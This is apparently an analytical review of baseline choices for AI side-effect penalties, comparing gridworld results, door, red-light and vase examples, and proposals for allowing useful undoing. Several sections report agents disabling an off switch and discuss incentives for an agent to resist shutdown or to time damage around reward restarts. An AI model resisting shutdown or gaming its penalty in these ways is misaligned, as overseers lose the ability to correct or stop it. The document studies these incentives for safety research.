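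### Conflicting results for the off switch

Krakovna and colleagues also ran their agents in the off-switch world, which they took from Turner and colleagues. The two sets of results agree wherever they overlap, except for the starting-state baseline:

| Penalty | Krakovna and colleagues | Turner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state, absolute changes | Leaves the switch alone | Disables the switch |
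| Starting state, decreases only | Leaves the switch alone | Not tested |
| Inaction, absolute changes | Leaves the switch alone | Leaves the switch alone |
| Inaction, decreases only | Disables the switch | Disables the switch |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts, absolute changes | Not tested | Leaves the switch alone |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts, decreases only | Not tested | Disables the switch |

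The weight is a more likely cause of the conflict than the deviation measure, which can't explain it alone because both groups tested attainable utility with absolute changes. Turner and colleagues fixed the weight at 0.67 but report that their starting-state agent leaves the switch alone once the weight exceeds 1. Krakovna and colleagues searched for the weight with the best hidden performance, so they would have picked a large weight if only a large one protected the switch.

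That search succeeds especially easily in this world because the best outcome doesn't require the agent to reach its goal. A penalty large enough to make the goal worthless can therefore get a perfect score. An agent with no reason to finish its task also has no need to stay switched on. If this is what happened, the good result is little evidence of whether the starting-state baseline discourages an agent from resisting shutdown when it still has something to gain by staying on.

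The groups also treated shutdown differently. Turner and colleagues' planner compared the starting state with a simulated future in which the agent was off, which could give the agent a reason to disable the switch. Krakovna and colleagues used no rollouts with this baseline, so their agents probably had no such reason. But if this were the main cause of the different results, a larger penalty weight should have made Turner and colleagues' agent more likely to disable the switch, and they found the opposite. Neither group ran the obvious check of giving both kinds of agent the same range of weights.

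How a gridworld represents shutdown can also affect the results. Krakovna and colleagues report that the difference between penalizing absolute changes and penalizing decreases under the inaction baseline disappeared in another gridworld, where an interrupted agent gets stuck instead of reaching the end of the episode.

When the off switch was added to the first three worlds, none of the 16 penalties with a starting-state or inaction baseline did well in all four. With the inaction baseline, only one version of relative reachability had done well in the first three, and it disabled the switch because it ignores gains, which is also why it had not put the vase back.

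### Adding a default policy to a reward for future tasks

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues tested a reward given to an agent for being able to complete future tasks, with and without the inaction baseline. They generated this baseline with a default policy of doing nothing.

To compute the value of the future tasks, the exact agents stored a value for every combination of state and goal, while the other agents used a small neural network that estimates how quickly an agent can get from any state to any goal. The results below are averages per episode over the last 1,000 episodes, with 10 random seeds for the exact agents and 50 for the agents with networks.

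| Auxiliary reward | Interference in Sushi | Side effects in Vase | Side effects in Box | Side effects with two boxes and two coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no default policy, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, default policy, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, no default policy, network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
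| Future tasks, default policy, network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

In this experiment's Vase world, the vase stands on the shortest route to the goal, and there is no conveyor belt. In the last world, the agent has to collect coins and can do so faster by pushing boxes to where it can't retrieve them.

The exact agent took the sushi in every episode without the default policy and in none with it. This test was harder than the earlier one because the route past the sushi was now longer than the direct route, so the agent gave up time to interfere. The difference was smaller for the network agents. The remaining interference of 0.05 is probably due to errors in the network's estimates, since the exact agent with the same reward never interfered.

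Only the Sushi world provides evidence about the choice of baseline. In the other worlds, nothing changes unless the agent acts, so if it does nothing, every future task that was possible at the start remains possible. The network agents' scores in those worlds are the same with and without the default policy.

The reward for being able to return to the start, which corresponds to unreachability with the starting-state baseline, produced the same pattern as in 2019. It did not make the agent interfere with the sushi, but it also did not protect the boxes.

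Krakovna and colleagues also chose the weight by a method a designer could use, taking the largest value that still let the agent earn the full task reward, or at least 90% of it for the networks. This method requires no knowledge of the hidden side effects, so their successes are stronger evidence than those of 2019.

The paper recommends the inaction baseline over stepwise inaction, but none of its experiments compares the two. The recommendation is based on a worked example that the authors did not implement as a test environment.

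### What a small world can settle

An experiment in a small environment can prove that an incentive exists. If an agent with a perfect model takes the sushi off the belt at every penalty weight, wrong predictions or too little training can't explain the behaviour. One such case refutes the claim that a penalty never causes interference. In a larger environment, the same behaviour might have many causes.

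Good results are weaker evidence than bad ones because they depend on which worlds the researchers chose. The sushi and pallet worlds reveal flaws in the starting-state baseline, the rescued vase reveals flaws in the inaction baseline, and the off switch reveals flaws in one-step comparisons and penalties on decreases. None of these worlds was designed to reveal flaws in stepwise inaction with rollouts, which is partly why it shows none. Krakovna and colleagues describe avoiding these behaviours as a bare minimum and expect that there may be other bad incentives.

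Using perfect models also hides a practical difference between the baselines. An exact simulator can predict the long alternative history that the inaction baseline requires as reliably as it predicts a future that starts from the actual state. The runs last 20 steps, which gives the actual world and the simulated copy little time to diverge, so the experiments can't show how an inaction baseline would perform after months of operation.

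The experiments also don't test the main argument for stepwise inaction, which is that it accounts for people's responses to the agent. The people in these worlds eat, pace or wait according to fixed rules, and none of them change their plans because of something the agent did earlier.

### Larger environments

In 2019, Wainwright and Eckersley wrote that relative reachability and attainable utility needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments such as their own SafeLife. A year later, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied attainable utility to SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. SafeLife has billions of states, many possible side effects and, in some levels, random events, whereas the earlier gridworlds each had dozens of states and one possible side effect.

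Their agent used the stepwise inaction baseline without rollouts. It learned a single auxiliary reward function from 100,000 steps of random exploration. They trained it for five million steps on most tasks, alongside an agent with no penalty and a "naive" agent whose penalty was roughly the number of cells that differed from the start of the level.

| SafeLife task | Side effects with attainable utility, compared with no penalty | Naive agent |
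|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, easier levels | 28% | Few side effects, less reward |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Create patterns, more green cells nearby | 63% | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Create patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | Usually no reward at all |

The last column compares reward and side effects with those of the attainable-utility agent. In the three static tasks, the naive agent protected the green patterns at least as well as the attainable-utility agent did. In the task with random cells, the naive agent wandered erratically and usually achieved nothing, while the attainable-utility agent earned 111% of the reward of the agent without a penalty.

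This result is consistent with what we would expect from a starting-state baseline, but the experiment can't show that the baseline caused it, because the naive agent also used a different deviation measure. Counting changed cells does not distinguish moving a crate across a room from wedging it into a corner, and Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli attribute some of the lost reward to this. A fair test would have included an agent that combined attainable utility with the starting-state baseline, but they did not train one, nor did they train an agent with the inaction baseline.

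The scoring also favoured the naive agent in the static tasks. SafeLife's side-effect score uses the inaction baseline, which in a static level is the starting state, so the naive penalty was close to the test score. The attainable-utility agent was trained with a stepwise penalty but scored against the inaction baseline.

### Baselines in work from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly chosen a baseline because of earlier arguments. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* uses stepwise inaction. Its experiments cover six layouts of a 7-by-5 grid and add or remove whole reward terms, but they never vary the baseline. Varying it could hardly have revealed a difference in interference, because the trapped person doesn't move and the vats stay intact until the agent smashes them, so no change happens by default for the agent to prevent. The damage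 is also immediate, so a penalty without rollouts misses none of it.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses a one-step comparison with a no-op to decide which of an AI agent's actions an insurer should price, rather than to train an agent. An action counts if, compared with the no-op, it changes the probabilities for the next state of something outside the agent, such as a ledger or a database, and the agent cannot reverse the change by itself within agreed limits of time and cost.

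*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a theoretical paper, compares how people act when they rely on an AI adviser with how they would act without it. At deployment, one can in principle observe this baseline by watching the person work alone. But people lose skills they no longer practise, so the comparison becomes less accurate over time. The analysis keeps the baseline fixed and leaves its drift to future work.

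Among these recent works, only *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* varied its baseline in an experiment. A coding agent proposed several fixes for each of 300 software problems, and some contained deliberate vulnerabilities. The penalty compared weaker models' ratings of each fix with their ratings of a baseline fix. That baseline was a minimal attempt at the problem, the fix with the lowest penalty, or the fix the raters preferred under one of two rules. With a target of 10%, the system accepted vulnerable fixes in 9.8% to 11.1% of cases, depending on the baseline.

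The similar rates are weak evidence that the baseline doesn't matter, because the system keeps adjusting the penalty's weight to bring the rate to the target. A poor baseline would more likely reduce the number of working fixes, which the comparison does not report. All four baselines also concern a single decision, so none corresponds to the starting state or to a world in which the agent never acted.

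## Delayed effects the agent has no reason to undo

A robot that jumps over a ditch has its own reason to land safely, because a damaged robot can't finish its task. But many delayed effects harm only things that have nothing to do with the task. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues argued that stepwise inaction fails in some of these cases even with rollouts. The agent loses points for the predicted harm when it takes the action that will cause it, and then has no reason to prevent the harm.

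### An open door

In one example, an agent's task is to go from a house to a store, which requires opening the front door. If the agent leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. The agent can prevent this by closing the door behind it.

| Stage | Agent leaves the door open | Agent closes the door |
|---|---|---|
| Start | At home, door closed, vase intact | At home, door closed, vase intact |
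| After opening the door | Outside, door open, vase intact | Outside, door open, vase intact |
| One step later | Outside, door open, vase broken | Outside, door closed, vase intact |
| End | At the store, vase broken | At the store, vase intact |

When the agent opens the door, the penalty compares two simulated futures. In one, the agent takes a no-op instead, so it is still at home behind a closed door and the vase is whole. In the other, the agent opens the door and then does nothing more, so the door stays open and the vase breaks. The agent therefore loses points for a broken vase while the real vase is still intact.

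At the next step, both simulated futures start from the open door. The vase breaks whether the agent does nothing or walks away, so walking away adds no penalty. Closing the door would save the vase but would not restore the points the agent has already lost.

Suppose the agent loses 10 points for a broken vase, counted once, and 1 point for the effort of closing the door. We ignore discounting and all other differences between the two worlds, such as where the agent is standing.

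| | Stepwise with rollouts, leaves door open | Stepwise with rollouts, closes door | Inaction, leaves door open | Inaction, closes door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the door | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Next step | 0 | −1 | −10 | −1 |
| Total | −10 | −11 | −10 | −1 |

Under the inaction baseline, the door is always closed and the vase intact in the copy of the world, so the agent scores 9 points higher if it closes the door. The difference would be larger if the penalty counted the broken vase at every later step, as it normally does with this baseline.

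A one-step penalty without rollouts, like the one used in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), would probably give the agent a total of about 0 if it leaves the door open and −1 if it closes it. Rollouts lower both totals by 10, so leaving the door open is still better by 1 point.

A larger penalty weight doesn't help. Suppose reaching the store is worth 50 points and the penalty for the vase is multiplied by a weight β. With stepwise inaction, the agent earns 50 − 10β if it leaves the door open, 49 − 10β if it closes the door, and 0 if it stays at home. It leaves the door open when β is below 5 and stays at home when β is above 5. No weight makes it go to the store and close the door. Under the inaction baseline, closing the door earns 49 points whatever the weight, while leaving it open earns 50 − 10β, so the agent closes the door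 whenever β is above 0.1.

The problem arises only if every way of doing the task sets up the delayed harm. If the house also had a door that swings shut by itself, the vase would survive in the simulated future after the agent used that door, so the agent would choose it to avoid losing 10 points. Rollouts can lead the agent to choose a safer first step, but they don't give it a reason to prevent the harm after a risky one.

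### A car approaching a red light

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020; Vika is the name Krakovna uses on the forum LessWrong) gives a second example, in which a person's life is at stake. An agent drives along a straight road and earns its reward at the far end. Once the agent has accelerated, the car keeps a constant speed, so if the agent takes the no-op, the car keeps moving. A pedestrian is crossing at a red light ahead, so the agent needs to stop at the light and then accelerate again.

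When the agent first accelerates, the rollout shows the car running the light and hitting the pedestrian, so the agent loses points for the collision whether or not it later stops. Once the car is moving, the collision is what happens if the agent does nothing, so driving on adds no penalty. Stopping deviates from this new default, and the agent would probably lose points for it. The inaction baseline compares the actual world with one in which the car never set off, so it gives the agent a reason to stop.

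One commenter on the post asked whether an impact measure should also evaluate the baseline, since the default outcome in this case is the one that should not happen. Krakovna replied that the baseline is only meant to filter out effects the agent did not cause, such as a death that occurs when nobody has deployed the agent.

By that standard, the stepwise baseline filters out too much in this example. The pedestrian is in danger only because the agent set the car in motion, but one step later the baseline already includes that danger.

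### Means and purposes

Closing the door and stopping the car are forms of offsetting, which researchers had treated as misbehaviour. Turner and colleagues, for example, wrote that an agent should not build a car and then immediately take it apart. Krakovna said on AXRP that the stepwise baseline at first seemed clearly better because it prevents offsetting, but that the later work on future tasks changed this view.

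According to Krakovna and colleagues, whether offsetting is desirable depends on whether the effect is part of the task's objective. The agent opens the door only to get to the store, so it should close the door afterwards. But it takes a vase off a conveyor belt to keep the vase whole, so it should not put it back. Lindner and colleagues generalize this by arguing that an agent should be free to undo effects that were only instrumental to the task, but not the consequences of completing it.

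Each of the three baselines gets one of the standard examples wrong:

| Baseline | Does the agent close the house door? | Does it leave the rescued vase safe? | Does it leave the sushi alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inaction | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | No | Yes | Yes |

The answers for the door follow from the argument above. The other answers match the gridworld results for most versions of relative reachability and attainable utility.

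Stepwise inaction handles the door badly for the same reason that it handles the rescued vase well. Under the usual deviation measures, the agent can't regain lost points by putting the vase back or closing the door.

A single action can also have effects of both kinds. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, proposed a test case in which an agent builds a nuclear power plant and should then clean up the resulting pollution. Krakovna considers this equivalent to the door example. But the plant also supplies electricity, and if the agent had never acted, there would be neither pollution nor electricity. The inaction baseline therefore gives the agent a reason to clean up the pollution and a reason to cut off the power. The stepwise baseline gives it no reason to do either. Krakovna said in the same interview that intended consequences can be hard to separate from side effects, and she had no good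 answer to which baseline is right.

### Whether a different deviation measure would help

Lindner and colleagues write that the agent receives one penalty for opening the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Krakovna said on AXRP that the stepwise baseline would also penalize closing it. Each description fits a different deviation measure:

| How the measure treats gains, with stepwise inaction and rollouts | Leaves door open | Closes door |
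|---|---|---|
| Ignores them (decreases only, no discounting) | −10 | −11 |
| Penalizes them (absolute changes) | −10 | −21 |
| Rewards them | −10 | −1 |

With absolute changes, the agent loses another 10 points for closing the door, because the vase would have broken if it had done nothing. A measure that rewarded gains would make the agent close the door, but it would also reward the agent for taking the sushi off the belt, since that preserves options that would otherwise disappear.

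Another way to give the agent credit for undoing an effect is to make the total penalty depend only on its final impact, as *All's Well That Ends Well* does. In the version that Naiff and Goel describe, the penalty at each step is γ times the new distance from the baseline minus the old distance. If later penalties are discounted by γ as usual, the intermediate distances cancel in the sum, leaving only the final distance multiplied by γᵀ for a run of *T* steps. An agent that closes the door in time ends with an intact vase and loses only 1 point for closing the door. But if the distance is measured from an inaction baseline, the agent can also recover the penalty for rescuing a vase by putting it back on the belt.

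The inaction baseline handles both vases correctly when combined with an existing measure that counts only decreases and doesn't discount. A broken vase in the house is a loss, so the agent closes the door, and it leaves the rescued vase alone, as in the 2019 experiments of Krakovna and colleagues.

This works only because the purpose of the belt task is to preserve something. Suppose an agent earns its reward for lighting a fuse that will demolish an old chimney a few steps later. The fallen chimney counts as a loss of 10, and the agent can put out the fuse for 1 point of effort. Leaving aside the reward for lighting the fuse, the totals are the same as for the door. Under the inaction baseline, the agent loses 10 points if it lets the fuse burn and 1 if it puts the fuse out, so it saves the chimney. Under stepwise inaction with rollouts, it loses 10 points if it lets the fuse burn and 11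 if it puts the fuse out, so it lets the fuse burn, as the designer wants.

In both the door and the fuse cases, the agent starts a process that will destroy something, and it can easily stop that process. So a penalty that depends only on the states and on what the agent can reach from them can't make the agent close the door without also making it put out the fuse. The information that distinguishes the two cases has to come from somewhere else, such as the task reward.

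### Pedestrians and pigeons

In a comment on Vika's post, Stuart Armstrong drew a different lesson from the red-light example. Killing a pedestrian is bad, but making a pigeon fly off the road is fine, so he thought impact measures need more semantic structure. By this he meant information about what the things in the world are, beyond whether they have changed.

Krakovna replied that the example raises a separate issue, how much each effect matters, which the deviation measure should determine. The baseline should give the agent a reason to undo any delayed effect, whether it concerns a pedestrian or a pigeon. Relative reachability and attainable utility already weigh effects differently to some extent, because killing a pedestrian removes more options than startling a pigeon.

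The door example supports Krakovna on this point. If the harm were 100 times as bad, the stepwise totals would be −1,000 for leaving the door open and −1,001 for closing it, so even a perfect estimate of the harm would not give the agent a reason to prevent it.

But the fuse example requires a different kind of semantic knowledge, namely which changes the task is meant to produce. Later in the discussion, Krakovna agreed that impact measures probably need some semantic structure, and suggested that agents might learn part of it by observing how people have arranged the world.

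Alexander Turner added that some effects, such as a vase breaking on the other side of the planet, are too far away to change what the agent can achieve. This could matter for delayed effects, because the agent has often left by the time they occur. If it never needs to return to the house, a measure based on its own options may give the vase so little weight that closing the door is not worthwhile even under the inaction baseline.

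### Simulating an agent that closes the door

Lindner and colleagues propose simulating the agent's current policy after its action. If the agent is going to close the door, the vase survives in the simulated future, so opening the door incurs no stepwise penalty for the vase. If the baseline future still uses inaction and the measure counts only decreases, without discounting, the agent loses 10 points if it leaves the door open and 1 point if it closes the door, as under the inaction baseline.

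With absolute changes, the proposal doesn't solve the problem. The agent avoids the penalty for opening the door but loses 10 points for closing it, because the vase would break if the agent did nothing. Its total is −11, so it still does better by leaving the door open.

When the new rollout policy makes the agent close the door, it also makes the agent put out the fuse. If the agent plans to put it out, the chimney is still standing in the simulated future, so lighting the fuse incurs no penalty. The agent gets its reward for lighting the fuse, loses 1 point for putting it out, and leaves the chimney standing.

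## Proposals that allow useful undoing and protect the finished task

An agent that opens the front door on its way to the store should close it, and an agent that lights a fuse under an old chimney should let it burn. A penalty based only on states can't produce both behaviours. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers proposed four ways to add the missing information. All four start from the inaction baseline, which already gives the agent a reason to close the door, and are meant to stop the agent from also undoing the task.

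### Rewarding every state in which the task is done

Krakovna and colleagues suggest keeping the inaction baseline and changing the task reward. In the conveyor-belt example, the agent originally earned 50 points once, for taking the vase off the belt. Under their proposal, it earns a point for each step the vase is whole, so it loses reward if it puts the vase back.

Suppose the run lasts 20 steps and the vase breaks at step 4 if the agent does nothing. Let *p* = β · d be the weighted penalty for each step when the vase is whole in one world and broken in the other. The agent can leave the vase alone, take it off the belt at step 2 and keep it safe, or take it off and later put it back, in which case it breaks at step 6.

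| What the agent does | Steps with vase whole | Steps with penalty | Total, *p* = 0.5 | Total, *p* = 1 | Total, *p* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the vase on the belt | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Takes it off and keeps it safe | 20 | 17 | 11.5 | 3 | −5.5 |
| Takes it off and puts it back | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The agent keeps the vase safe whenever *p* is below 1, because each extra step with a whole vase then adds more reward than penalty, however long the run lasts and whatever the discount factor. If *p* is above 1, the agent never rescues the vase. No weight makes it rescue the vase and then put it back. With relative reachability and absolute changes in a world with only the states "whole" and "broken", d is ½, so the condition is β < 2. In general, β · d must be below the reward per step.

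The same change solves the fuse problem. If the agent earns 50 points when the chimney comes down, instead of when it lights the fuse, it ends with 40 after a penalty of 10 for the lost chimney, but with −1 if it puts the fuse out. The change doesn't affect the door example, because the reward for reaching the store is the same whether the door is open or closed.

In her interview with AXRP (2021), Krakovna said that under this proposal the reward specifies what to do and the penalty specifies what not to do. A designer already relies on the reward to outweigh the penalty for breaking eggs to make an omelette, so relying on it to protect a rescued vase is a small extension. She also said that the one-time reward had caused trouble in the first version of the vase environment, where the agent kept putting the vase back on the belt and taking it off again to collect the reward. She stopped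 this with what she called a hack, changing the layout so that the agent could never catch up with a vase it had put back. A reward for whole vases removes the agent's reason to put them back.

The wording of the reward matters, though. Krakovna and colleagues mention rewarding states with the vase off the belt as an alternative. This probably makes no difference in their gridworld, but in a real room the agent could take the vase off the belt and then smash it on the floor. It would still earn the reward, and the broken vase would match the baseline.

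### Three objections to continuing reward

Lindner and colleagues object that the rewarded states may have side effects of their own. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its task may also be large enough to make it ignore those side effects.

The problem is easy to see with relative reachability, where d can never exceed 1. With a reward of 1 point per step, any β below 1 guarantees that the agent won't undo the finished task. But the penalty is then always smaller than the reward, so once the task is done, the agent gains more than it loses at every step, no matter how much damage it did. It still has a reason to choose the less harmful of two methods. If the only method is very harmful, though, the penalty can't make the agent give up the task unless the run is too short to earn back the points it lost before finishing.

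A higher weight brings back offsetting if the difference between the two worlds grows. Suppose β is 2 and curing a disease causes a deviation d of 0.2 at first, and d rises by 0.01 a month as survivors take jobs and have children. After 30 months, d reaches 0.5 and the penalty equals the reward. From then on, the agent would gain by undoing the cure.

Many tasks also have no finished state to reward. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent may collect rewards at various times during a run. In their chemical plant example, the controller's reward is proportional to the production rate. Another example is a robot that delivers parcels all day. If its designer tried to protect each delivery by rewarding the robot for every step at which the parcel is still at the right address, the robot would have a reason to stop the recipient from taking the parcel elsewhere.

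The vase example has the same weakness. If the vase's owner decides to throw it away, an agent that earns a point for every step with a whole vase has an incentive to prevent that. The inaction baseline doesn't discourage this, because the vase broke long ago in that baseline and the agent already loses points for the difference. The agent's behavior also wouldn't count as interference under the formal definition, which sets the task reward to zero.

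Lindner and colleagues' remaining objection concerns shutdown. An agent that has collected a one-time reward has no more task reward to lose if somebody switches it off. With continuing reward, it loses 1 − *p* points for each remaining step. At *p* = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, an agent with no fixed end to its run loses about 50 points. Any weight low enough to protect the vase also makes 1 − *p* positive, so the designer can't adjust β to remove one incentive without the other.

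This objection assumes that shutdown ends the reward, as it does when shutdown ends the episode. If the agent's objective also counted the steps after shutdown, the agent would keep earning reward for an intact vase and would have less reason to resist. A penalty on absolute changes may also help. In the off-switch experiments of Krakovna and colleagues, agents with that penalty and the inaction baseline did not interfere with the switch, but they had no continuing reward to protect.

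Filan raised a more basic difficulty on AXRP. People want a cure for cancer so that patients can live longer and do things with their lives, and they want inventions like the internet for uses that nobody can list in advance. An agent could earn its reward and still make its invention useless. For example, an agent rewarded for every step at which a cure exists could still offset the fall in the death rate. Krakovna agreed that specifying all the good consequences would be difficult and wasn't sure it was feasible.

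### Restarting the baseline when reward arrives

Krakovna's fallback for such cases changes the inaction baseline but not the reward. Whenever the agent receives a task reward, the designer replaces the copy of the world with a new copy of the actual world at that moment.

When the agent takes the vase off the belt at step 2, it collects 50 points and the copy of the world restarts with the vase already safe. If the agent then does nothing, the two worlds stay identical. If it puts the vase back and the vase breaks at step 6, the worlds differ for the remaining 15 steps. With a penalty of 1 point per step, the agent ends with 50 points if it keeps the vase safe and 35 if it puts it back. Under the ordinary inaction baseline, the totals were 33 and 48.

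In the door example, the agent earns nothing until it reaches the store, so the door in the copy is still closed when the agent decides whether to close its own. It would lose 10 points for a broken vase but only 1 for closing the door, so it closes the door. This baseline also handles the fuse correctly, even if the agent is rewarded for lighting it. The new copy contains a burning fuse, so the chimney falls in both worlds and the agent gains nothing by putting the fuse out.

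The new copy has to keep changing after the restart, because a baseline fixed at the last rewarded state would give the agent the same reason to interfere as the starting-state baseline does.

The method works only if rewards are sparse, given rarely and only for real achievements. Designers often add small intermediate rewards, called shaping terms, to help an agent learn. Suppose the agent earns a point for every step towards the store. It gets a point as it walks through the front door, the copy restarts with the door open, and the vase breaks in both worlds. If rewards arrive at every step, the restarted baseline becomes the stepwise one. For the same reason, combining this method with a reward for every state in which the task is done removes the difference between the two baselines.

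Restarting also hides delayed effects. Suppose the agent leaves the door open and reaches the store one step later, but the wind takes three more steps to knock the vase over. When the agent reaches the store, the vase is still whole in both worlds, so comparing them shows no loss. The later damage is missed too, because either the run continues with a new copy that already has the open door, so the vase breaks in both worlds, or the run ends and there is no further comparison. The designer therefore needs inaction rollouts at every restart and at the end of the run to compare the futures that follow from the actual state and the old copy.

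These rollouts avoid the fault of stepwise rollouts in the door example, because the comparison takes place only when the agent reaches the store. If the agent has closed the door by then, the vase survives in both futures and it loses only the 1 point for closing the door.

The agent has no such reason to deal with effects that remain after the reward. In Filan's power-plant example, if the reward arrives when the plant starts running, the new copy contains a running plant and its future emissions. The rollout at the restart penalizes the agent once for the pollution, whether or not the agent cleans it up later. The agent correctly keeps the electricity on, but it also fails to clean up the pollution.

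The agent can also influence when the restart happens. Suppose it scratches a wall and loses 1 point per step until the next restart. The total penalty is about 10 points if it scratches the wall ten steps before the reward, but about 1 if it does so on the last step. An agent that has to do some damage will delay it until just before a reward, and an agent that has already done some will look for the nearest reward that restarts the copy.

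On AXRP, Krakovna described this as a partially stepwise baseline and said it felt "a bit hacky". She also mentioned restarting the baseline after each completed sub-task. This is appealing partly because an agent that runs continuously would otherwise be compared with a world in which it had been idle for years, and that world becomes less relevant over time to what the agent should do now.

### Comparing over a limited window

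Naiff and Goel's window scheme restarts the inaction baseline every τ steps. The agent can therefore open and close a door within one window with little penalty. A footbridge it built ten years ago is part of the starting state of every recent window, so the agent has no reason to tear the bridge down.

The length of the window determines whether the method protects the rescued vase. With a 20-step window, the calculation matches the ordinary inaction baseline, and the agent puts the vase back. With a 3-step window, the agent takes the vase off the belt at step 2, and the window ends before the vase in the copy breaks at step 4. The next copy starts with a safe vase, so the agent leaves it alone.

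The window would therefore have to be long enough to include the harm from an open door and short enough to exclude the breakage that the agent has prevented. Some lengths would work in these two examples, because the wind knocks the vase over one step after the door opens, while the vase on the belt would have broken two steps after the rescue. But the wind could just as easily take an hour, since a task's unwanted effects don't have to arrive before the wanted ones.

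The window limits the agent's gain from offsetting to at most τ steps' worth of avoided penalties, so a small negative reward for moving might be enough to deter offsetting. The window doesn't limit the harm, though, because a vase that the agent puts back on the belt stays broken after the window ends.

Fixed windows also give the agent a reason to time its actions. If it opens the front door on the last step of a window, the next copy starts with the door open, so the agent loses nothing when the vase breaks. Adding rollouts at the end of each window would remove this advantage but bring back offsetting. At the end of the 3-step window, the belt vase would break in the rollout from the copy but not in the rollout from the actual state. Under absolute changes, the agent would lose points for this difference unless it put the vase back at step 3.

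Restarting when the reward arrives leaves the agent no time to undo the task between collecting the reward and the comparison. A window that closes after a fixed number of steps usually leaves time for this.

### Tracing what follows from the goal

Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph to separate the two kinds of undoing. Each node in the graph stands for a feature of the world, and arrows run from each cause to its direct effects, called its children. If the task is to reach a certain goal state, the designer finds that state in the graph and follows the arrows from it to its children. The new baseline would stop the agent from interfering with those children but leave it free to undo anything else.

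In the belt example, the goal is "vase off the belt", and an arrow leads from it to "vase whole", so the agent must leave the vase whole. In the door example, the goal is "agent at the store". The broken vase in the house results from "door open", which is a step toward the goal, not an effect of it, so the agent may close the door.

Taken literally, the rule would protect only the goal's children, which is too narrow. A cure leads to patients surviving, which leads to fewer deaths that year. An agent forbidden to interfere with the survivors could still bring the number of deaths back up by other means. The rule would have to protect all of the goal's descendants in the causal graph.

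But the arrows in the causal graph show only what causes what, not which effects anybody wants. If the goal is "power plant running", both the electricity and the pollution follow from it, so the rule would forbid the agent to clean up the pollution. If the designer chose "city has electricity" as the goal instead, the pollution would follow from running the plant, which is only a means to that goal, and the agent could remove it. So the designer still has to decide what the task is for, as with a reward for finished states, although choosing one node well may be easier than specifying a reward for every consequence.

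The designer also needs the graph, which Lindner and colleagues assume is available. Drawing one for a household or a city would take much of the knowledge that side-effect penalties are supposed to make unnecessary. Lindner and colleagues also don't specify how to turn the graph into a baseline state. One possibility would be to restart only part of the copy when the agent reaches the goal, so that the features that follow from the goal take their actual values and the rest continue as if the agent had never acted.

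This approach is hard to apply to tasks without a goal state, because there is no single node from which to follow the arrows. For example, a taxi agent earns a reward for each passenger it drops off, and each drop-off is both the end of one trip and a step towards the next. If every rewarded state counts as a goal, then nearly everything the taxi does after the first trip follows from some earlier goal. The rule would protect a gate the taxi left open on its second trip, because the taxi wouldn't have been at that gate without the first trip. If only the last reward counts, the rule protects none of the earlier trips.

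Lindner and colleagues leave this problem open and suggest causal influence diagrams as a framework. These are causal graphs with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and rewards. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) builds on such diagrams and on a technique from medical statistics that measures a treatment's effect along some causal paths but not others. It aims to keep an agent from using certain parts of the world as a means to an end, which is different from deciding which of its own effects the agent may undo.

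### Penalties that depend on elapsed time

Most of these proposals inherit another problem from the inaction baseline. The penalty depends on elapsed time, so it lacks the Markov property. In the vase example, an agent standing next to a rescued vase receives no penalty at step 3 but loses 1 point at step 4, although nothing in its own world has changed.

Learning algorithms need the property because they reuse what they have learned. Tabular Q-learning, for example, updates the same stored value each time it encounters a given state-action pair. If the penalty for that pair changes over time, the algorithm averages over the different cases, and the result may be wrong for all of them.

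The obvious remedy is to add a clock to the state. On a grid with 20-step runs, this multiplies the number of entries by up to 20. An agent that acts once a second for a month would pass through about 2.6 million time steps and never see the same one twice, so it could learn little from repetition. Another option is to add the copy's current state to the actual state, since the two together determine the penalty. This also works for a copy that restarts when rewards arrive, but the agent then has to learn about pairs of states.

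Krakovna suggested two repairs, a baseline state picked at random from a run of inaction and a single penalty at the start, but both have drawbacks. The random baseline can bring back interference. Suppose the person would eat the sushi at step 4 and the designer randomly picks one of the 21 states from step 0 to step 20. The sushi is still there in 4 of those states, or 19%. With relative reachability, counting only decreases and without discounting, the agent gets an average penalty of 0.19 × ½, or about 0.10 per step before weighting, for letting the person eat, and no penalty for keeping the sushi, so it takes the sushi. If the penalty counts absolute changes instead, keeping the sushi brings a penalty of about 0.40 per step, because the sushi is gone in the other 81% of cases, so the agent leaves it alone. Picking only from late states would also reduce the problem.

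For the single penalty, the designer simulates both the agent's policy and inaction for a random number of steps *N*, then compares the two final states. This gives a learning algorithm little guidance, because one number for the whole policy doesn't show which action broke the vase.

A single penalty does not remove the incentive to undo the task. If *N* is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 20, an agent that keeps the rescued vase safe differs from inaction for 17 of the 20 values, while an agent that puts it back differs for 2. The designer would still need to reward every state in which the vase is whole.

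The step-by-step penalty in *All's Well That Ends Well* is more practical because the agent can learn from changes in distance by trial and error, without simulating its policy. In the paper's gridworld tests, the penalty prevented side effects while letting the agent complete its tasks. But if the designer measures distance from a moving inaction baseline, each change in distance still depends on the time.

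### No direct tests so far

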